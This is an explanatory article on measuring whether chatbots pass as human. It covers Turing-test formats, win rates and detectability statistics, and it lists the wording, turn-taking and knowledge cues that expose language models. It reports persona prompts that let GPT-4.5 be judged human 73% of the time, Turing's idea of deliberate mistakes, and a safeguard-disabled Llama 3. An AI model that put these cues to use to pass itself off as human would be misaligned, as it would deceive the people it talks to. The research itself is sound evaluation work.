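# Measuring whether a conversational AI passes as human

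## What it means for a chatbot to seem human

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers measure how human a chatbot seems in several ways. Some don't tell people what they are talking to and ask them to guess whether it is a machine. Others score the wording of the chatbot's replies, or study how people behave towards it when they know it is a chatbot.

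These methods measure different things. People may mistake a chatbot for a person, its replies may sound like a person's, and someone who knows it is a machine may treat it like a person anyway. Any of these can happen without the others.

### Turing's imitation game

The Turing test is the oldest of these methods. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and wanted to replace it with something more definite. He started with a three-person game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman who are out of sight and tries to work out which is which from their typed answers. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing supposed that her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. He then asked whether the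 interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

In the now-familiar form of the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a machine and a human at the same time and must say which is which. They communicate by text because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for its looks or voice. The hidden conversation partner, human or machine, is still called a *witness*, which was Turing's term. The *judge* is the person or program that decides, and a judge who also asks the questions is an *interrogator*.

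This is the three-party form of the test, with one interrogator and two witnesses. The two-party form has only one witness. Turing mentions it briefly when he compares the game "with the player B omitted" to an oral exam that tests whether a student understands something or has merely learnt it by rote. In a 1952 radio discussion, he described another version, in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player (Proudfoot, *The Turing Test*, 2024).

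Results mean different things in the three-party and two-party forms of the test. In the three-party form, exactly one of the two witnesses is human, so the interrogator has to choose between them. The natural number to report is the *win rate*, the share of paired comparisons in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Pure guessing gives a win rate of about 50%. In the two-party form, a judge can give every witness the same verdict. According to Proudfoot, Turing worried that jurors would call every player a machine to avoid the embarrassment of falling for one. Calling too many witnesses human is just as much of a problem. Judging 60% of the machines human is less impressive if the same judges called 85% of the humans human, so a two-party result should include both figures.

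Turing did not set a clear pass mark. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. Some later writers take this as the standard, which means the machine must win at least 30% of the time. Others want it to beat chance by winning more than 50% of the time. A third standard comes from Turing's original game, in which interrogators try to tell a man from a woman. If they mix those two up in 40 games out of 100, the machine does well when they mistake it for the human about as often. Any claim that a machine passed therefore needs to specify the test's conditions. A machine *passes* a stated test when the judges in that test cannot reliably tell it from a human.

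Turing meant all this to bear on thinking. On Proudfoot's reading, doing well in the game was enough to credit a machine with thought, though an intelligent machine might do badly. But the game always rewarded imitation, including imitation of human weaknesses. In a specimen answer in the 1950 paper, a witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* quotes his 1952 broadcast, in which he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like".

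Current models can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, but that ability is not what makes them pass as human. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of a three-party experiment, reports that GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% when the researchers told it what sort of person to play and 36% when they did not, though it had the same knowledge both times. Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist who worked on the study, concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". In 1950 it was reasonable to think that a test of imitation would also test intelligence, because a machine able to chat about sonnets and chess would have to be clever. Philosophers still disagree about whether success is also evidence of thought. On one view, which Proudfoot has defended, a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinking thing, so it could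 hardly succeed without thinking. Anyone who only wants to rate chatbots can leave that argument open and read the result as a measure of how well a system imitates a person under particular conditions.

### Fooling a judge, sounding human, being treated as human

A Turing test measures only whether a judge can tell the system from a person. The result depends as much on the set-up as on the machine. A different judge, a longer conversation or a different instruction to the model can change it.

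How human the replies sound is a separate question, and it applies even when nobody is trying to deceive anybody. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) study *human-like tone*, meaning wording that suggests a particular person is speaking. They point out that humans produce all language, yet "I love you!" strikes many people as more human than "2 + 2 = 4". Some of their examples are answers to the question of whether the chatbot loves the feeling of sun on its skin. An answer with little human-like tone begins "Generative language models do not have a physical form", while one with more begins "Sorry, but I don't have a physical form". The content is nearly the same, and neither answer could fool anyone because both make clear that the speaker is a machine, but the apology and the "I" make the second sound more like a person. Conversely, a car park notice has hardly any human-like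 tone, even though a person wrote it.

Some people fall in love with chatbots they know to be machines. Turing's paper includes "make some one fall in love with it" in a list of things that, according to sceptics, no machine would ever do. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members, where people discuss their relationships with chatbots. One member wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." Another regularly asks a companion named Wren about the code and probabilities behind his answers, and found that these explanations made their feelings for him stronger.

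A Turing test would be pointless for users like these, because they already know they are talking to a chatbot. It would show only that the chatbot doesn't fool them, and would miss what is interesting about the relationship. The posts show that people can love a chatbot while knowing what it is, but they are weak evidence of how common this is among chatbot users in general, because they were among the most popular posts in a forum that exists to support such relationships.

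A system like Wren is usually called a *companion chatbot*, meaning one that people design or use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The definition includes use because people also form relationships with general-purpose systems. Of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues classified, 36.7% mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another general-purpose OpenAI system, while 1.6% mentioned one with Replika, an app built for companionship. *Anthropomorphism* means attributing human qualities to a system, and the example of Wren suggests that it does not require a false belief about what the system is. *Emotional dependence* is a narrower term for reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that the user finds hard to reduce. Studies measure it on different scales, and a user can be fond of a chatbot without depending on it.

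Most anthropomorphism is much milder than love. In *How Do People Ascribe Humanness to Chatbots?*, Rapp, Boldi and colleagues (2023) read 1,060 real conversations with a customer-care chatbot that had few human-like features. They looked at how customers addressed the chatbot rather than asking for their impressions. Customers credited it with more or less humanness as the conversation went on, and with some human abilities but not others. Much depended on what the customers thought they were doing, since a person who believes they are filling in a complaint form will not write as they would to a human agent. This method is limited because conversation logs record behaviour but not belief, and a customer who types "thank you so much" may think there is an employee at the other end or may just be polite to machines.

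Confusing these questions has practical consequences. New York and California, for instance, require chatbots to remind users that they are not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that such rules rest on a mistaken idea of why people get attached. A reminder can correct a false belief about who is talking, but it has nothing to correct if the user already knows. Campos-Castillo adds that people tend to confide in a chatbot precisely because they know it isn't human. Conversely, a scammer's bot may pass as a person for weeks, and its victim may feel nothing for it after finding out.

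### Cues, traces and scores

The remaining vocabulary is easier to follow with an example, here an invented one. A user writes to a chatbot: "They just cancelled my flight." Reply A runs to 58 words:

> I'm so sorry to hear about your cancelled flight! That must be incredibly frustrating. Here are some steps you can take:
>
> 1. Contact your airline and ask about rebooking options.
> 2. Check whether you qualify for a refund or compensation.
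> 3. Keep your receipts for meals and accommodation.
>
> Let me know if you would like help with any of these steps!

Reply B has 12:

> ugh, thats the worst. did they put you on another one yet?

A *cue* is any feature of a reply or conversation that a judge can use to decide whether the speaker is human. Length, the missing apostrophe in reply B and the exclamation marks in reply A are all cues. A *trace* is a cue that suggests the speaker is a language model. Reply A has at least three traces: the stock phrase of sympathy, the numbered list for someone who had not asked for advice, and the offer of further help at the end. Reply B has none of these. Cues are evidence, but a judge can misread them, because a language model can easily produce reply B, and a conscientious airline employee might well send reply A, which is the more useful of the two.

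The sympathy in reply A also shows that sounding human can make a chatbot less likely to fool a judge. "I'm so sorry" adds human-like tone because it is warm and in the first person. Cheng and colleagues include a similar pleasantry, "Happy to help!", in an example of extreme human-like tone. But a judge who has used chatbots a lot has seen such phrases many times and will take them as traces of a machine.

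A rater can score the two replies by counting traces of a language model, where a lower number is better for passing as human, or by rating human-likeness directly, where a higher number is better. Counting traces gives reply A a 3 and reply B a 0. A low trace count doesn't always mean a high human-likeness rating. The reply "OK." contains no trace of a language model, but it gives a judge very little reason to imagine a person.

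Researchers often collect direct ratings with a tool from survey research, the *Likert rating*, which records how far someone agrees with a statement on a fixed scale, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) uses statements such as "Keeps replies brief and casual without over-explaining". Reply A would probably get a 1 on that statement and reply B a 5. People can give these ratings, but *HAL* uses a *model judge*, a language model that rates or classifies conversations. Hasan and colleagues then combine the ratings on many statements into a *human-likeness score*, a single number that places a conversation on a scale from machine-like to human-like. Researchers can compute this score for a single conversation, whereas a win rate requires a human witness for comparison.

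None of these numbers measures how the user treats the chatbot. Evidence of that includes whether the user writes back "aw, thank you, you always know what to say", whether they come back the next evening, and what they tell a researcher who asks. Someone might well do all of this after reply A.

The quicker of two common ways to change how human a model seems is a *persona prompt*, an instruction that tells the model what kind of person to act as. A model that would by default send something like reply A may send something like reply B if its instructions describe a tired 24-year-old who texts in lowercase. The UC San Diego experiment used such prompts to disguise the machine. Members of the Reddit forum also write persona prompts, but not as a disguise. One member advises having the chatbot describe its own style in detail, saving the description, and putting it back into the instructions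 whenever the companion starts to sound like someone else.

The slower way is *preference training*, which changes the model itself. The model trains on pairs of outputs, one of which is preferred, and afterwards produces more of the preferred kind. Hasan and colleagues use a version called direct preference optimization (DPO) to make models come across as more human in conversation. Cheng and colleagues use DPO to make a model sound less human, partly because users in the preference data they examined tended to favour the less human-like answers.

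## Verdicts on whole conversations

The simplest way to rate a chatbot is to have people talk to it, or read a conversation it took part in, and then give a single verdict of human or machine. Researchers report the percentage of each verdict. These percentages are simple to compute, but readers can easily misinterpret them.

### Questioning two witnesses at once

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes in full the three-party experiment at UC San Diego. The interrogator had two chat windows on a split screen and sent the first message in each. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which witness was the human, rated their confidence and typed a reason. The machine's replies arrived after a delay that depended on their length, so that instant answers wouldn't give it away.

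The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, with an average age of 21, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, with an average age of 39. Everyone played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness, and interrogators weren't told between rounds whether their verdicts were right. They played 1,023 games in total. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the interrogator saw about four replies from each witness before deciding.

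The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s that imitates a psychotherapist. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Llama under two prompts, one plain and one with a persona, and GPT-4o under the plain prompt only. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also supplied things a human player would know, such as recent news and, for the undergraduate games, the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added a character to play, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

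The win rates in the five-minute games were as follows:

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The study included ELIZA to check whether interrogators were trying. A win rate near 50% can mean that a machine is indistinguishable from a person, but interrogators who choose at random will produce the same number. Random choices would have given ELIZA about 50% too, but it got 23%, so most interrogators were trying.

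The check isn't very strict, though. If everyone who wasn't guessing spotted ELIZA, as many as 46% of the verdicts on it could have been random guesses, half of them wrong. Guessing moves every win rate towards 50%, so it can make a detectable machine look better than it is, but it cannot raise a win rate to 73%.

### What the persona prompt did

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. With the plain prompt, the same model did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of players. Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's account of the study, is that the models can appear human-like but are less good at working out how to do so.

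One objection is that people did part of the work by describing the character. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions, ELIZA included, and that a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it admits to being one. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model instead of prompting for it. This is a fair defence of the claim that the machine passed, but it also means that the 73% measures the model and the prompt together. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt because it did best of five in a preliminary study, so the result shows how well a model can impersonate a person when carefully prompted. A chatbot without such a prompt is much easier to recognise as a machine.

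GPT-4o's 21% in the table should be compared with GPT-4.5's 36%, not its 73%, because GPT-4o was tested only without the persona. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier two-party test in which GPT-4o did have a persona. Judges took it for a human 77% of the time, and took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. The two GPT-4o tests differed both in the prompt and in whether judges had a human witness for comparison, so the scores of 21% and 77% alone don't show how much each difference mattered.

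The verdict also depends on the pass mark. GPT-4.5 and Llama both pass with the plain prompt under the 30% standard that some writers take from Turing's forecast. ELIZA comes within three points of passing among the Prolific players, which is a good reason not to use that standard.

### Winning more than half the time

Adding the two groups together, GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 185 of its 254 games, or 72.8%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, which allows for the luck involved in a limited number of games, gives

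0.728 ± 1.96 × √(0.728 × 0.272 / 254) = 0.728 ± 0.055

or roughly 67% to 78%. By design, each interrogator met this witness only once, so the verdicts come from different people, as the formula assumes. The whole interval lies well above 50%.

Strictly speaking, the interrogators could tell the human and AI witnesses apart. They sorted them fairly consistently but put the labels on the wrong way round, so reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time.

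Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can be judged human more often than a real person because interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and of an AI. A machine can fit the first idea and avoid the second better than a particular student or Prolific worker does. People would differ in this too, so if two humans competed as witnesses, one might well win most of the games because of how they write. Jones and Bergen also wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well as the machine if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means only that it was more convincing to these interrogators than these witnesses were, and the witnesses were mostly just being themselves.

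Llama's overall win rate of 56% averages 65% in one group and 45% among the undergraduates, so it is weaker evidence of true indistinguishability than it looks. Llama won 49 of its 108 games with undergraduates, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 55%. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because it is not significantly below 50%. But the interval is also consistent with undergraduates being able to spot Llama nearly two times out of three. With so few games, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one, so Llama's pass is much less secure than GPT-4.5's.

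### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Four replies provide little evidence, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with conversations fixed at fifteen minutes. 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona prompt.

GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), Llama won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Even with three times as long, the interrogators could not reliably identify either language model. GPT-5's advantage over the human witnesses was small, with a 95% interval for its win rate of about 51% to 67%.

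GPT-4.5 won 76% of its games among Prolific players and GPT-5 won 59%, but GPT-5's games were also ten minutes longer, so the drop could come from the model, the extra time or both. Llama is a fairer comparison because it played under both time limits. Its win rate among Prolific players fell from 65% to 56% in the longer games, but with about 150 games under each limit, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Longer conversations may help interrogators a little, but these results are not enough to show it, and the games were far shorter than the weeks over which a scammer might write to someone.

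### Reading stored conversations

In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), judges looked at finished responses, without questioning anyone, and said whether a human or a machine had produced each one. The study's 72,191 tests, with 1,916 human judges, covered six tasks, including captioning pictures and naming the main colour in an image. Conversation accounts for 11,265 of the verdicts, from 504 judges. That count and the other results below come from the 2025 manuscript of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*.

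For the conversation task, Zhang and colleagues first collected chats between two humans, two machines, or one of each. Most chats had 24 messages, on a set topic such as films or food. The human speakers didn't know whether they were talking to a human or a machine, and were told to chat as if texting a friend or a stranger. Judges later read the first 3, 6, 9 or more messages, up to all 24, and labelled each speaker. They couldn't ask the speakers questions to test a suspicion. To catch judges who weren't reading, the researchers asked them to identify the topic of each chat and included some obviously artificial conversations.

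The machine speakers were old even when the study came out. They were BlenderBot 3 (released by Meta in 2022), two versions of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002 and text-curie-001), and ChatGPT. The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 only in an additional set of longer chats of up to 48 messages. The main conversation result is therefore about the first generation of convincing chatbots, and is weak evidence about current ones.

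Judges correctly called human speakers human 66% of the time and machine speakers machines 47% of the time. To compress the two figures into one, Zhang and colleagues define *detectability*. Write p(H|H) for the probability that a judge answers "human" when the speaker is human, and p(M|M) for the probability that a judge answers "machine" when the speaker is a machine. Then

detectability = ½ × (p(H|H) + p(M|M)) = ½ × (0.66 + 0.47) = 0.565

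Detectability is the share of correct verdicts when half the speakers are human. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who guesses scores 0.5. Scores can fall below 0.5 for the same reason that win rates can exceed 50%. When GPT-4o had to name three objects in a picture, its detectability was 0.44, so judges would have done better by guessing.

The conversation score of 0.565 is only slightly better than guessing, but judges did better when a human talked to a machine. In those conversations they recognised 68% of the humans and 56% of the machines, a detectability of 0.62. When both speakers were human or both were machines, they recognised 64% of the humans and 43% of the machines, a detectability of about 0.54. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges are better at comparing two speakers than at assessing one in isolation, which would support Jones and Bergen's preference for the three-party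 form. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the models may write differently when talking to a person, and both explanations may be true.

### Sensitivity and bias

Detectability doesn't distinguish a judge who always answers "human" from one who tosses a coin. The first has a p(H|H) of 1 and a p(M|M) of 0, but both score 0.5. Zhang and colleagues point this out and publish the separate percentages for that reason. Readers can use those percentages to calculate how well judges tell humans from machines (their *sensitivity*) and how readily judges answer "human" whoever is talking (their *bias*).

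The standard method comes from signal detection theory, which deals with telling two kinds of thing apart under uncertainty. The method assumes that every speaker gives the judge some impression of humanness, and that the impressions from human and AI speakers each form a bell curve. The human curve is centred a little higher, but the two overlap. The judge answers "human" whenever the impression is above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations.

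The calculation uses the two rates at which judges answered "human", which were 66% for humans and 53% for machines (the remainder after the 47%). The function z turns each rate into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = z(0.66) − z(0.53) = 0.412 − 0.075 = 0.34

A d′ of zero would mean that the curves for machines and humans coincide. At 0.34 they still share about 87% of their area, so most impressions a machine leaves could just as well have come from a human.

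The bias comes from the same two positions, averaged and with the sign reversed:

c = −½ × (0.412 + 0.075) = −0.24

A value of zero means the threshold is midway between the curves. A negative value means the judge leans towards "human". These judges leaned that way, answering "human" about 60% of the time although only half the speakers were human.

Here the bias hardly affects overall accuracy. Unbiased judges with the same sensitivity would have been right about 57% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy observed. But the bias does affect how impressive the machine looks. A suspicious judge with the same d′ of 0.34 who calls only 20% of machines human will call only about 31% of people human. The share of machines that pass would then be 20% instead of 53%, even though they would be no easier to tell from people.

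The three-party form removes this bias because the interrogator must call exactly one witness human. The same bell-curve model then gives d′ as √2 × z(share of correct verdicts). Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt were right in 27.2% of games, so d′ = √2 × z(0.272) = −0.86. The minus sign means that the machine seemed more human than the person on average. Ignoring the sign, this is more than twice the 0.34 for Zhang and colleagues' readers, so Jones and Bergen's interrogators reacted to a larger difference between human and machine, and were misled by it. The comparison is rough because it assumes equally wide curves in both studies and combines judges of varying skill, as well as several different models in the reading task.

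### The same test with another set-up

Zhang and colleagues also tried a live test, in which a judge used a phone app to question one human and one machine. The judges were right every time, but this is weak evidence against Jones and Bergen's findings. The machine was GPT-3.5, an older model that sometimes answered personal questions by saying it was an artificial intelligence program. The test had only ten conversations, averaging two and a half exchanges each. In three of them the human was pretending to be a machine, so the machine was trying to pass in only seven. Seven correct verdicts out of seven are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true accuracy as low as 59%.

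The researchers then switched to a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards disabled and collected 188 trials with 28 participants. The judges were no longer always right, but they became more accurate as the conversation went on.

GPT-3.5 also had a persona in this test. One example is Mia, a 31-year-old award-winning chef who is committed to sustainable dining and has a brother who farms organically and a partner who is a food critic. The persona includes little about how Mia writes, beyond keeping answers short and simple, whereas Jones and Bergen's prompt described a manner of talking. The models were different too, and neither study tested biography against manner, so it is unclear whether the prompts explain why one machine won no games and the other won most of them.

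Other conditions change the results less. In Zhang and colleagues' reading task, detectability was 60% for chats about technology and 53% for chats about music. In Jones and Bergen's games, undergraduates did better than Prolific players against every machine, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The human witnesses matter as much as the interrogators, because a machine's win rate depends on which humans it is compared with. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate was against American students and online workers typing short messages to strangers. It doesn't show how the same model would do against a novelist or a customer-service agent working from a script.

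Newer models would not necessarily score higher. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in either study, and AI has advanced a great deal since, but being good at other tasks does not reliably make a model good at passing as human. In Zhang and colleagues' machine-to-machine chats, judges labelled BlenderBot human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for real people talking to each other. ChatGPT, a far more capable system, imitated people slightly less well than BlenderBot. A late-2026 model therefore needs its own test, with its own prompt and its own human witnesses.

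Even a well-run test doesn't show what gave the machine away, which is what a developer would most like to know. The verdict is a single word, so an interrogator who picks a witness because of a typo counts the same as one who picks that witness because the conversation flowed well. Jones and Bergen asked for reasons, but many interrogators could offer only a gut feeling. Comparing win rates between prompts doesn't help much either, because the persona changed the speaker's vocabulary, temperament and apparent age at once, and any of these could have made the difference.

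## The cues that give a language model away

Interrogators who have more than a gut feeling can name something that made a witness seem human or mechanical. Some researchers count features in human and machine transcripts instead of asking judges. The cues from both methods fit fairly well into five groups, ordered from the surface of the text to what it implies about the speaker.

### Wording and punctuation

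Suppose someone complains about a bad week at work and gets the reply "That sounds like a genuinely challenging situation, and your frustration is completely valid." The reply has no errors, slang or hesitation. People typing in a hurry drop apostrophes, abbreviate words and abandon sentences halfway.

In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play customers who write to a business, then tested whether its messages would pass for real ones. Annotators saw two dialogues at a time, one with a real customer and one with a simulated customer, and picked the real one using a guide the researchers had written. It lists fillers such as "um", typing errors, dialect and uneven sentence lengths as signs of a human, and perfect punctuation, uniform sentences and textbook wording as signs of a machine. The researchers also warned annotators about "reverse disguise" (typos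 and fillers that a model inserts on purpose) and told them to judge the whole dialogue rather than a single slip.

Repeating an ordinary phrase too often can give a language model away. Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, compared 200 transcripts of real telephone calls, mostly between strangers, with simulated calls on the same topics in which a language model wrote both sides. The models were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two open models, Vicuna and Wayfarer. In one set of GPT-4 calls, 24% of all turns began with "absolutely", and another 7.5% used "I couldn't agree more".

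### Length, layout and register

One cue is what Chen and colleagues' guide calls an information dump, where a model gives several details at once. People usually make one point at a time and wait for the next question. If a car dealer asks what a customer is looking for, a real customer may just type "SUV", while a model playing the customer is more likely to write "I'm looking for a family SUV for around 20,000, mainly for commuting, and I'd also like to know about financing." The guide doesn't treat length alone as decisive, since some people write long messages and a model can write short ones.

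In Mayor and colleagues' telephone calls, people averaged 14 words per turn once they had reached the main topic. GPT-4 averaged 53 to 56 words and Claude 78 to 84, while Vicuna and Wayfarer stayed under 20. Long turns are more surprising on the telephone, where speakers have to plan as they talk and listeners interrupt, than in a written chat.

A numbered list in a casual message, or a sequence of "first", "second" and "finally", gives a model away more than the message's length does. Register, the kind of vocabulary and grammar that suits a situation, is harder to spot. *Evaluating chatbot authenticity in simulations of spoken interaction* compares a 100-million-word collection of real British English with about 290,000 words that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced while playing conversation partners for learners of English. The chatbots' side of the conversation was more like writing than speech.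 It had a higher proportion of content words and fewer expressions such as "I think" and "you know", which show a speaker's attitude or keep a conversation going.

### Turn-taking

A speaker soon seems mechanical if every reply repeats the other person's word, agrees, and ends with a question, though any one of these is normal. For example, someone writes "I hate airports" and gets the reply "Airports can be so stressful! What do you hate most about them?"

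Mayor and colleagues measured this mirroring by scoring how similar each turn was in meaning to the one before. The human calls scored 0.57 over the first five pairs of turns on the main topic and 0.55 over the next five, while one set of GPT-4 calls rose from 0.80 to 0.83. Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people* quotes Lucas Bietti, one of the researchers, calling the models "a bit too eager to imitate". The GPT-4 figures may overstate the mirroring a human partner would notice, because the same model wrote both sides of each call and turns by one author tend to be alike.

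The models also misused the small words that people use to manage a conversation. People on the telephone say "uh-huh" by itself to show that they are listening. The models rarely produced "uh-huh", and when they did, they often continued into a full turn.

The models' openings and closings were too uniform. Nearly every machine-written opening included "how are you", compared with fewer than 30% of the human ones. People took 12 turns on average to reach the topic, while GPT-4 and Claude took between four and eight. In the models' closings, the two invented strangers said effusively how much they had enjoyed the call, and in many cases they arranged to talk again or meet.

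Language models imitating a person often fail to end the conversation when the person would. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,000 real English conversations between people and a chatbot. Each model saw the person's first message and the chatbot's answer, then had to write the person's next message or indicate that there wouldn't be one. The person had left at that point in 62% of the conversations, but the models predicted an ending in only 1% to 13%, depending on the model. Changing the prompt made little difference. An interrogator in a five-minute Turing test would miss this cue because the time limit ends the conversation.

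Deflecting questions is another trace in this group. A witness asked for its dog's name might reply, "Ha, good question! Are you a dog person?" A person with a dog would normally just give the name.

### Knowledge and memory

An interrogator making small talk asks who won the 1987 Tour de France. "Stephen Roche, who also won the Giro d'Italia that year" is correct but suspicious, because most people would say "no idea lol". Turing expected this problem when he suggested that a machine should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

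A related cue is that the speaker never seems unsure. Chen and colleagues' guide describes an "all-knowing user" who understands every instruction immediately and supplies every detail, whereas real customers ask "what does this mean?" Memory can also seem wrong, either because it is too exact, as when a speaker quotes a trivial remark from forty messages ago word for word, or because it fails, as when a speaker mentions a sister after claiming to be an only child. People who are lying also contradict themselves, so a contradiction may reveal that a persona is invented without showing whether a person or a model invented it.

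### Self and feeling

A lack of concrete personal detail can give a model away. "I had a relaxing weekend and enjoyed some quality time with family!" could come from almost anyone, while "drove to my brothers and his dishwasher flooded the kitchen" suggests a particular person's life. Chen and colleagues' guide lists such details as signs of a human, including "just got off work" and a low phone battery. A model can easily invent them, but often doesn't unless instructed to.

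A language model can give itself away by expressing emotion too evenly or too strongly. A chatbot that responds to a lost phone charger and a death in the family with the same warm paragraph seems not to distinguish between them. Another cue in the guide is emotion that doesn't fit the person. A customer whose profile says "short-tempered" is out of character if they thank the agent in every message.

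### The traces in replies A and B

The two invented replies to "They just cancelled my flight" can be marked group by group:

| Group | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and punctuation | Faultless spelling, "incredibly frustrating", two exclamation marks | "ugh", lowercase, missing apostrophe |
| Length, layout and register | 58 words, numbered list, written style | 12 words, conversational style |
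| Turn-taking | Repeats the user's news back, ends with an offer of help | Ends on a question about what happened next |
| Knowledge and memory | Covers rebooking, refunds and receipts without asking anything | Asks for a fact it doesn't have |
| Self and feeling | Stock sympathy, nothing personal | Brief reaction, nothing personal |

Reply A has possible traces in every group, but some are stronger than others. Faultless spelling is weak evidence because plenty of people spell well. The numbered list is much stronger evidence because hardly anyone numbers their advice to a friend. Reply B's question is not a trace by itself, but it would become one if every later message also ended with a question. A 12-word message also gives the writer little room to mention their life.

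Many cues only show up over several turns, so longer samples should be easier to judge. Mayor and colleagues tested this. Among 741 people who each read four turns, 44% judged the human calls to be human and 38% judged the machine-written ones to be human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 340 people who each read at least 400 words, the figures were 64% and 29%.

### Cues judges use and cues that work

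A judge can rely heavily on a cue that doesn't help. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier account of their five-minute games, sorted the interrogators' reasons and compared how often each kind led to a correct verdict. Linguistic style was the most common, at 27% of reasons, followed by interactional dynamics, or how the conversation flowed, at 23%. Interrogators were most accurate when they cited how a witness handled questions or something the witness didn't know.

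Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, but saying something strange was among the most accurate strategies. Small talk is easy to imitate because so much of it is predictable. A strange remark has no standard answer, so a person may reply "what??" while a model may answer with a polite interpretation. However, interrogators chose their own strategies, and those who said strange things may have been better judges to begin with. Finding out whether the strategy itself helped would require an experiment that assigned strategies at random.

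A cue works to the extent that it is more common in one kind of speaker than the other. Mayor and colleagues' counts allow a rough calculation. People said "okay" or "all right" while closing 83% of their calls, so 17% of human closings lacked it. Nearly all the machine-written closings lacked it too. Its absence is therefore about 1 / 0.17 ≈ 6 times as common in the machine calls. For a reader who starts out thinking that human and machine are equally likely, a closing without "okay" raises the probability of a machine to

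1 / (1 + 0.17) ≈ 0.85

or 85%, for these models and this kind of call.

The readers didn't seem to use this cue. They judged 43% of the real closings human, compared with 62% for one set of Claude closings. The real openings scored even lower, at 29%, perhaps because four turns of greetings contain only about 20 words. In the longer excerpts, readers judged one set of Claude calls human 48% of the time, even though its turns were six times too long. Vicuna and Wayfarer, whose turn lengths and mirroring were close to the human figures, were judged human only 18% and 16% of the time. Each set had just four or five excerpts, so one odd conversation could shift its score a lot. Still, a model can match people on the features that linguists count and fail to pass as human for some other reason.

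Judges can also notice a real difference but describe it incorrectly. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions. One discussion in each pair was real, and in the other, GPT-4o or Llama 3 had rewritten every comment at about its original length. The judges picked the real discussion 61% of the time and afterwards described what had helped them.

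Bouleimen and colleagues analysed the answers of the 58 judges who were right at least 80% of the time. These judges mentioned style in 82.5% of their answers, citing stiff wording, missing slang or humour, and too much politeness, among other cues. Missing humour and sarcasm is the top style cue in the paper's text, but formality is the top one in its table. The judges mentioned content in 49.1% of answers, such as users who agreed with each other too much or explained too much. They mentioned length in 14%, though the researchers had matched the lengths. The researchers suggest that the models put less information into the same number of words, which would make their comments feel long.

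These 58 judges may not have been especially skilled. Most people judged six pairs, so getting 80% right meant at least five correct answers. If everyone had the same 61% chance on every pair, the probability of getting five or six right would be

6 × 0.61⁵ × 0.39 + 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.25

and about 51 of the 203 would have qualified by luck. The actual number was only slightly higher. Their answers are a good record of what people notice, but weak evidence that noticing it improves accuracy.

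### Why traces expire

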